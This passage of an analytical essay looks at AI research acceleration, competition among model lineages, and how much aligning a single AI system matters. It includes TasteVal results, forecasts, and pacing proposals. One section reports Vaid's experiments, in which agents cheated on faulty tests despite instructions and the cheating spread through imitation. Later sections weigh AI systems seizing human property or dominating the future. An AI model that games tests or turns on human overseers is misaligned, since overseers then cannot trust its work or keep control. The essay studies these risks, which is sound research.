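The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. It falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies, which suggests that Anthropic has recently improved faster than the frontier as a whole. Anthropic may be pulling ahead, or it may have spent part of the period catching up.

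Suppose the company advances at twice the old pace while its rivals advance at 1.4 times. In a year it makes two years of progress at the old rate, and they make 1.4. The rivals would need about five more months to make up the difference, so the company's lead would grow by about five months a year, though its rivals would remain competitive for some time.

Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right about that risk, its rivals are close enough to benefit from such information.

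*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the effect of better judgment from that of faster coding. Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models eight open-ended research problems, such as choosing the best training text from a large, messy collection. The model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also had 24 human experts work under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline.

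Researchers measured how much computing a model needed to reach a given score. If an expert needed 20 hours and a model needed 10, the model had a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent range of 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every 3 months after that.

The table uses these rates and the lead-time formula to estimate how large an advantage the measured lags would give the leader. It assumes that a follower improves at the same rate as the leader, only later.

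| Lead | Advantage if efficiency doubles every 14 months | Advantage if it doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 7 months | 1.4 times | 5 times |
| 9 months | 1.6 times | 8 times |

The change in doubling time matters more than the dispute over the length of the lag, because even a nine-month lead at the old rate gave a smaller advantage than a four-month lead does at the new one. But neither advantage is close to decisive. At a doubling every 3 months, a leader would have to be about two and a half years ahead to be 1,000 times as efficient.

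The same experiment also gives a reason to doubt the right-hand column. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the newest models reach a good answer much sooner, but final scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. If that holds in real laboratories, a follower would reach nearly the same results as the leader, only later.

Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a component missing from the published literature. The same was true of the human submissions, so the comparison is not evidence that experts were more inventive. The results show that models can make fast progress by recombining known methods, which rivals with similar models can also do.

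When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of two models fell by about half. Real research often lacks a clear score. But an average run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. In a separate test, an older model that had to think longer between experiments became about 1.4 times as efficient, though with a wide margin of error. That gain equaled 1.4 months of progress at the current trend, and the longer thinking raised the cost by 53 percent. Any rich company, whether leader or follower, can buy a small advance this way.

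#### What forecasters make of the acceleration

The AI Futures Project's forecasts changed abruptly in response to METR's findings. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had hardly moved. Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. They define this as AI so good at research that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues all thought such an AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

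They calculated that AI was already making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4 percent. A surprise this large is a good reason to revise the model, and also a reason not to rely too heavily on the revised one. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their own doubling rate into the AI Futures Project's model, the chance that better research judgment alone would set off ever-faster progress rose from 51 to 88 percent, which shows how sensitive the model is. They call this calculation a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

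They also applied their result to an economic model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which the outcome depends on how much of the research AI does. If AI directs all of it, progress sustains itself under most of the assumptions they consider plausible. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only under the more optimistic half of those assumptions, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 percent of the budget.

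None of these forecasts predicts that one company would get the gains. That depends on whether followers can use AI of similar quality for their own research. Anyone can currently pay to rent some of the strongest research models, although their makers' terms restrict using them to build competitors. If a company stopped renting out its models just as they became able to replace its researchers, that would be the clearest sign that the race was turning into the kind Yudkowsky expected.

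### Counting lineages

The number of running copies is a poor guide to how many lineages are competing, since a company can run millions of instances of one model from the same weights. A standard formula from ecology and economics gives a better count. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the lineages' shares of all the AI work being done, the effective number of lineages is

*N* = 1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …)

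Six lineages with equal shares give *N* = 6. If their shares are 40, 30, 10, 10, 5 and 5 percent, *N* is only 3.6, no matter how many copies each has. One company's models may also be less distinct than their names suggest, because the company reuses data and training methods.

These lineages are growing at very different rates. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) found that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Revenue is a rough guide to how much customers use each company's models. If two companies started with equal revenue and one grew 3.5-fold while the other grew tenfold, the faster one would have 74 percent of their combined revenue after one year. This difference in growth is far larger than the 1 percent advantages in the earlier examples.

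Differential copying is already happening on a large scale, but revenue figures can't show whether the models' values affect which ones are copied more. Customers might prefer a model because it is more honest, or just because it writes better code.

Open weights make it harder to control which lineages survive. A company can withdraw a closed model from all its customers in a day, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year. Companies and regulators may therefore have good control over the copying of frontier models, but very little over the copying of models that reach the same performance a year later.

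### Cheating that spreads without selection

Experiments on groups of AI agents show that behavior can spread through a population without selection among lineages. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents came from only six frontier models, several of them made by OpenAI.

Vaid gave the agents programming problems that each had one faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test, or report the fault. An agent could also cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated.

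He then put agents into teams that shared a record of their members' earlier submissions. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 percent cheated. Vaid traced most of the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents who later saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

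To study how cheating spreads, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see six neighbors' previous work, but no label showed whether the system had accepted it. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Cheating among the others rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 percent.

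All the agents in these networks ran on the same OpenAI model with fixed weights. None gained extra copies by cheating, so they all had the same fitness and the selection term in Price's equation was zero. The whole change came from agents altering their behavior after seeing what others did, which belongs in the transmission term.

Differential copying could also produce this rise in cheating. If 11 of 100 agents cheat, imitation raises the number to 30 when 19 honest agents see the cheats and start cheating themselves. Under differential copying, no agent changes its behavior, but an operator keeps replacing honest agents with copies of the cheats until there are 30. To get from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds this way, cheats would have to leave about 51 percent more copies per round than honest agents. Imitation doesn't require cheats to be copied more often, which is one reason it can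 spread cheating so quickly.

A habit that agents pick up from each other can also disappear quickly. When agents who had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem within the same conversation, 70 percent cheated, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record had been empty. When fresh agents took over with only their predecessors' notes, 39 percent cheated. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. Restarting from the stored weights removes most of such a habit, but it would not reduce cheating that came from the weights themselves.

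Imitation could turn into selection if a company trained its next model on work that its tests had accepted. Any cheats in that work would then affect the weights, and every copy of the new model would inherit them. A good reviewer would do more to prevent this than to prevent imitation. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so almost none would have reached the training data. But 34 percent of the agents that saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat, even though the cheats they saw were nearly always marked as rejected.

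The models also differed from one another, as selection requires. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. This may not be a stable trait of Anthropic's models, because Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. The two studies used different settings, which may explain the reversal. If the reversal is real, a company can greatly change this behavior from one model to the next, and its training choices would matter more than slow selection among lineages. Vaid's tasks were all programming problems with a single faulty test, so other kinds of misconduct might spread less easily.

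### Proposals to slow the race

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was increasingly building its own successors and called on the industry to slow down (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require outside testing, allow the government to block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause, whereas Lifland and colleagues favor an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

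At the rate Jaffe and Sherburn measured, research efficiency grows by a factor of 1.6 to 2 in 60 to 90 days. If every developer waited that long, the leader would keep its place but use its advantage later. If only American developers waited, a rival four months behind could close as much as two or three months of the gap. A national rule would therefore tend to preserve competition between countries, unless chip controls delayed the foreign rival longer than the rule delayed the leader.

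On November 30 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something closer to common control. According to The Next Web, they wanted developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Four days later Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate, but objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers could easily game this measure and that it misses much of what makes models capable. A limit would probably narrow the gap in ability between the companies that accepted it, because followers could catch up while the leader waited at the limit.

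These proposals would affect when stronger models appear but would not limit how many copies of an existing model each company could run. Companies would still compete for customers with the models they had, and the more popular lineages would still spread. An agreement that also limited selection would have to cover deployment, including open-weight models already in circulation.

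## What follows for aligning a single AI

According to the selection argument, aligning any one AI matters less because competition sets long-run values. That would follow if competition were certain to set them, but it isn't certain. Anyone deciding how much effort to put into alignment therefore has to consider several outcomes, including some in which one system's values almost entirely determine the long-run result.

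The conclusion also applies only to the long run. If an AI helped someone release a plague, the result would be catastrophic regardless of which values competition later favored.

### How much one system's values count

If developers align an early AI system with their intended aims, and it outgrows the rest of the world, controls all copying and keeps its values fixed, those values direct the whole future. Millidge calls this "AI monotheism" and agrees with Yudkowsky that alignment is then almost all that matters. Agents of similar power can band together against one that behaves badly, but nobody can correct a system this dominant. But the aligned system has to be the one that wins, and if three projects are equally likely to dominate and only one has aligned its AI, the chance of that is one in three.

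If a few large groups of copies share power, the aligned system's values have influence roughly in proportion to its group's resources, and sometimes more. Suppose three groups hold 45, 45 and 10 percent, and any two can overrule the third. The smallest group is then as useful a partner as either of the large ones, so it can bargain for much more than a tenth of the gains. Millidge expects that minds which merged voluntarily would have to settle on values they could all accept, since a mind that doesn't care about paperclips won't join one devoted to making them. Copying also makes it more important to align the original, because every copy inherits its flaws.

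Among many rivals with stable values, the aligned system's lineage keeps the share it starts with. That might be a fifth of the world's resources if it is one of five equal rivals, or a hundredth if it is one of a hundred. The alignment work has a lasting effect, but only on that share.

Under selection, the aligned lineage's share of resources shrinks unless its values happen to be the competitive ones. If it starts with 20 percent of all resources and its rivals grow 1 percent faster per generation, its share falls to 8.5 percent after 100 generations, 2 percent after 250 and less than 0.2 percent after 500. With weekly generations, it falls to 2 percent in under five years.

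Selection also reduces the harm from failed alignment. A dominant system with the wrong values might leave a future worth almost nothing. In a competitive world, an AI with the wrong values would probably neither control everything nor keep those values forever. The future might then be worth, say, 10 percent of the best possible one if alignment failed and 12 percent if it succeeded.

### An illustrative sum

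The figures in this sum are invented, only to show how the outcomes combine. "Worth" is how much aligning the first system changes the long-run future, on a scale where 1 is the change if that system dominates. The few large groups have no separate row because they belong with the stable rivals if they keep their values and with selection if they don't.

| Outcome | Chance | Worth of alignment | Chance × worth |
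|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant system | 30% | 1 | 0.300 |
| Rivals with stable values | 30% | 0.2 | 0.060 |
| Rivals under selection | 40% | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.368 |

If selection were certain, the total would be 0.02, so under these assumptions alignment is worth about 18 times as much as it would be in that case. Selection is the most likely of the three outcomes, but it accounts for only about 2 percent of the total, while the dominant system accounts for more than 80 percent.

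The total depends heavily on the first probability. The next table varies that probability and splits the rest between the other two outcomes in the same three-to-four ratio as before.

| Chance of one dominant system | Expected worth of alignment |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.19 |
| 30% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.55 |

Each added percentage point raises the total by about 0.009. At 1 percent, roughly the chance Hanson gave in 2008 to a sudden rise by a single hand-coded AI, alignment is still worth five times as much as it would be if selection were certain. But most of that value comes from the case where rivals have stable values. Someone who also ruled out that case would get about 0.03. So anyone who shares Hanson's doubts about a single winner still has to show that competition would change values before concluding that alignment matters little.

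The sum depends on a favorable assumption that the aligned system is the one that dominates. If the chance of that is only one in three, the first row contributes 0.1 and the total falls to 0.168.

It is too pessimistic in another way, because it treats alignment as something done to one system. A method that aligns one AI can often align others, and rivals can copy it as they copy other discoveries. If all five equal rivals used it successfully, the worth of alignment in the stable outcome would rise from 0.2 to 1, and the total from 0.37 to 0.61. So research on how to align AI can be much more valuable than aligning any particular system. This fits Millidge's tentative advice for a world of many AIs, which is to make as many of them as aligned as possible. He doesn't think they all need the same values. People already align themselves to different things and mostly live together, and he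 hopes that AI systems with overlapping values would join forces against the few built to make paperclips.

### Whether early influence lasts

The figure of 0.02 for selection assumes that competition erases nearly all of the first systems' traits. But competition can have more than one stable result, and then the starting point affects which one emerges. For example, people drive on the left in some countries and on the right in others. Neither rule is better, but anyone who breaks the local one does badly, so the early choice persists.

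Something similar could happen with values. Suppose AI systems meet in pairs, and those that earn more points make more copies. Two trusting systems earn 3 points each when they meet. A trusting system that meets a guarded one earns nothing, and a guarded system earns 2 whichever kind it meets. If *x* is the share of trusting systems, they earn 3*x* on average, so they multiply faster than the guarded ones only when *x* is above two-thirds. A population that starts with 70 percent trusting systems becomes entirely trusting, and one that starts with 60 percent becomes entirely guarded.

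In this example, selection operates throughout, but alignment can still determine the outcome. Raising the initial share of trusting systems from 60 to 70 percent changes the long-run outcome, whereas raising it from 20 to 30 percent has no lasting effect. The outcome depends on the makeup of the early population, though any single system is unlikely to be decisive. A newcomer that won trust and then cheated could still upset the result.

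Early systems could also affect the rules later ones compete under. They might help write the standards AI agents use to identify themselves, enforce contracts or inspect one another. An AI with limited abilities and a narrow task could find and fix the security holes a hostile system would need to spread, which would give people more time to decide what to build next.

More ambitious alignment plans do badly under selection. In one, an AI loyal to humans gathers resources as fast as any rival and hands them over once the competition ends. The AI would have to redesign itself many times. If each redesign had a 99.9 percent chance of preserving its loyalty, the chance of it staying loyal through a thousand redesigns would be 37 percent. At 99 percent per redesign, the chance would be about 1 in 23,000. Stricter checks would raise the odds but slow the AI down.

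If values will keep changing anyway, developers might try to build AI whose own flourishing, and that of its descendants, would be good, instead of aiming for obedience. Parents do something similar when they try to raise children who will live well in circumstances the parents can't foresee. Brain emulations would meet this standard more easily than other AI because they start with human values, but developers will probably reach human-level AI without them. For other AI, people would need to know which features make human minds worth having and how to reproduce them. Developers would therefore still have to choose an AI's values, so this approach changes the target of alignment but still requires alignment work.

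The natural counterargument is that any early influence fades. Later minds will reinterpret the rules, find ways around them or replace them, and even a small yearly chance of this becomes a near certainty over a million years. If a set of rules has a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 50 percent chance of lasting 69 years. Living things still carry some ancient traits, but nobody could have predicted which ones would last.

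This objection is strong if competition goes on forever, but if competition ends, early influence has to last only until then. Rules with a 1 percent annual chance of collapse have about a 90 percent chance of lasting ten years. If a dominant institution or a stable settlement among rivals emerged within that time, it could make the early influence last by preserving whatever values then prevailed, perhaps for the millions of years that *AGI and Lock-in* considers feasible.

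### Law in place of shared values

Hanson thinks people worry too much about what AI systems will want. In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), he writes that it would help if robots living and working alongside humans disliked the things that crowding spoils, such as one's favorite beach, and liked the things that get cheaper when more people buy them. But he thinks it matters most that robots and humans accept the same law as a good enough way to settle disputes, so that the robots don't turn to predation or revolution. He argues that if robots get what they want mainly by trading for it, people should have little concern about exactly what they want.

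He compares planning for the later period, when robots are vastly more capable than people, to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they care mostly about whether the locals will respect their property. Humans could likewise live comfortably on their savings in a world they no longer ran.

In *Chalmers Reply #2*, a response to the philosopher David Chalmers, Hanson adds that AIs should keep the peace among themselves through the same or similar institutions that keep the peace between them and us. This might protect people. Suppose humans own 0.1 percent of the world's wealth, and taking it would make every AI's own property less secure, at a cost equal to 0.5 percent of the world's wealth. The AIs would lose five times what they gained. But if they could treat human property as a separate category, they could take it without this cost. This is a worry because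 many governments have protected their own citizens' land while taking land from other peoples.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a LessWrong post, describes a law that protects the weak because a large group has committed itself to crushing anyone who preys on them. This works until a majority of that group, weighted by power, changes its mind and decides, for instance, to dispose of the humans. Majorities today could rob minorities much more often than they do. If they are restrained by something that any agents or institutions would share, the law should hold among AIs as well. If they are restrained by empathy or a human tendency to conform, the AIs would need some of the same traits. Law would then depend on alignment, though a less complete alignment than a singleton requires.

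Trade could supply part of the restraint. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in the *Virginia Law Review* that under present law humans and AIs face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling or destroying the other. They propose giving AIs the legal rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. The two sides could then make many small bargains, and each would lose future gains by attacking.

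Suppose an AI could either seize assets worth 100 or gain 5 a year from trade that has a 96 percent chance of continuing each year. Trade is then worth 125 in total, more than the AI would gain from seizure. If the AI came to need people less and gained only 1 a year from trade, trade would be worth 25, and the AI would gain more from seizure. Rights alone can't prevent the AI from becoming less dependent on people, which is the change Mohseni describes.

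Property rights for AI could also strengthen selection. An AI that can keep its earnings can buy hardware and run more copies of itself, as Hanson's ems do. Salib and Goldstein's proposal might make peace more likely while weakening the human control over copying that Boudry and Friederich rely on. Weaker control would concern someone who shares Bostrom's fears, though perhaps not someone who accepts Hanson's view of changing values.

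### Changing what competition rewards

Bostrom would keep competition but change which traits succeed. He points out that society already helps determine which traits are "fit" through its laws, institutions and attitudes. It could therefore shape these influences so that conscious minds with varied interests, which he calls eudaemonic, do well.

Bostrom prefers his tax on outsourcing to a ban because a tax lets minds keep renting modules for the tasks where the gains are greatest. His goal is to maximize the resources that eudaemonic minds hold, or at least to keep those resources above zero, and this does not require eliminating all other minds. Robots with no inner life might own property and still leave eudaemonic minds better off if they added enough to total wealth. Laws against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values would help, but he thinks they would not be enough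 on their own.

The cost of the policy depends on how many minds it protects. Suppose eudaemonic minds increase their resources by 8 percent per generation and outsourcers by 10 percent, and a government transfers just enough from the outsourcers to the eudaemonic minds that both groups grow equally fast.

| Eudaemonic share of resources | Growth of both groups | Generations for an untaxed rival to double its relative size |
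|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.8% | 381 |
| 50% | 9.0% | 76 |

The table supports Bostrom's view that only a singleton could keep up such a policy in the long run, but it also shows that a country could protect a small population of eudaemonic minds for quite a while. At one generation a week, its untaxed rival would take about seven years to double in relative size. A country with some other advantage, such as better chips, might hold out longer.

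A singleton would remove the time limit, but Bostrom warns that it could become an oppressive regime that was global and permanent, and he treats the question of what policies to promote now as separate. His remedy also needs enforcers who can reliably tell which minds are conscious and which only appear to be, because a mind that could pass for eudaemonic would collect the subsidy. If AI systems do the auditing and collect the taxes, their values determine what competition rewards, so the selection argument's best-known remedy makes the alignment of a few systems very important.

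### Limiting population, variation and selection

In 2023 Millidge proposed acting on the evolutionary process more directly, by limiting the number of AI systems, the variation among them and the strength of selection. Price's equation gives a rough idea of what each limit could do. If a mind's number of successors rises linearly with how strongly it holds some value, the equation's selection term is proportional to the slope of that line times the variance in how strongly minds hold the value. Halving the slope halves the selection term, halving the standard deviation cuts it to a quarter, and doing both cuts it to an eighth.

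A limit on population is less dependable. It could reduce the number of lineages and slow the appearance of new variants. But if AI systems competed for a fixed number of places, selection might be as strong as before or stronger. The authority would also have to control how places passed from one system to another.

Limiting variation works only if the remaining values are acceptable. If nearly identical AIs shared a serious flaw, it would persist because there would be no better system to replace them. Limiting variation therefore makes it more important to align the systems people choose to keep. It also requires broad coordination, since one country that allowed unlimited copying and experimentation could supply the variants everyone else had banned. Downloadable models make that harder to prevent.

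Some variation may be worth keeping. In his 2025 talk, Millidge says that when a species becomes very common in nature, others benefit from specializing in countering it, which helps preserve diversity. He also says competition tends to produce cooperative values when agents have roughly equal power, meet repeatedly, remember how others behaved, can communicate, gain from working together, and can catch cheats. Policies that maintained these conditions among AI systems would let selection favor cooperative values, and would require less detailed control over each system's values.

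The cooperation might still exclude people. One commenter on the talk compared AI societies to corporations, which can make agreements and earn good reputations, although a world of only corporations would be dead. Another expected cooperation to flourish only after faster and more selfish systems had exploited and displaced humans. Millidge suggests connecting human brains more directly to AI so that people can take part, but this would require far better brain interfaces than today's. Without them, some of the cooperating AIs would already have to care about people, and developers would have to ensure this before competition determined which AIs spread.

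Limits on selection would probably have to start early too. In Quillette, Boudry cites an argument by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that AI able to evolve could be dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence. Rules that applied only above some threshold of general ability could leave less capable systems free to copy themselves and change without supervision.
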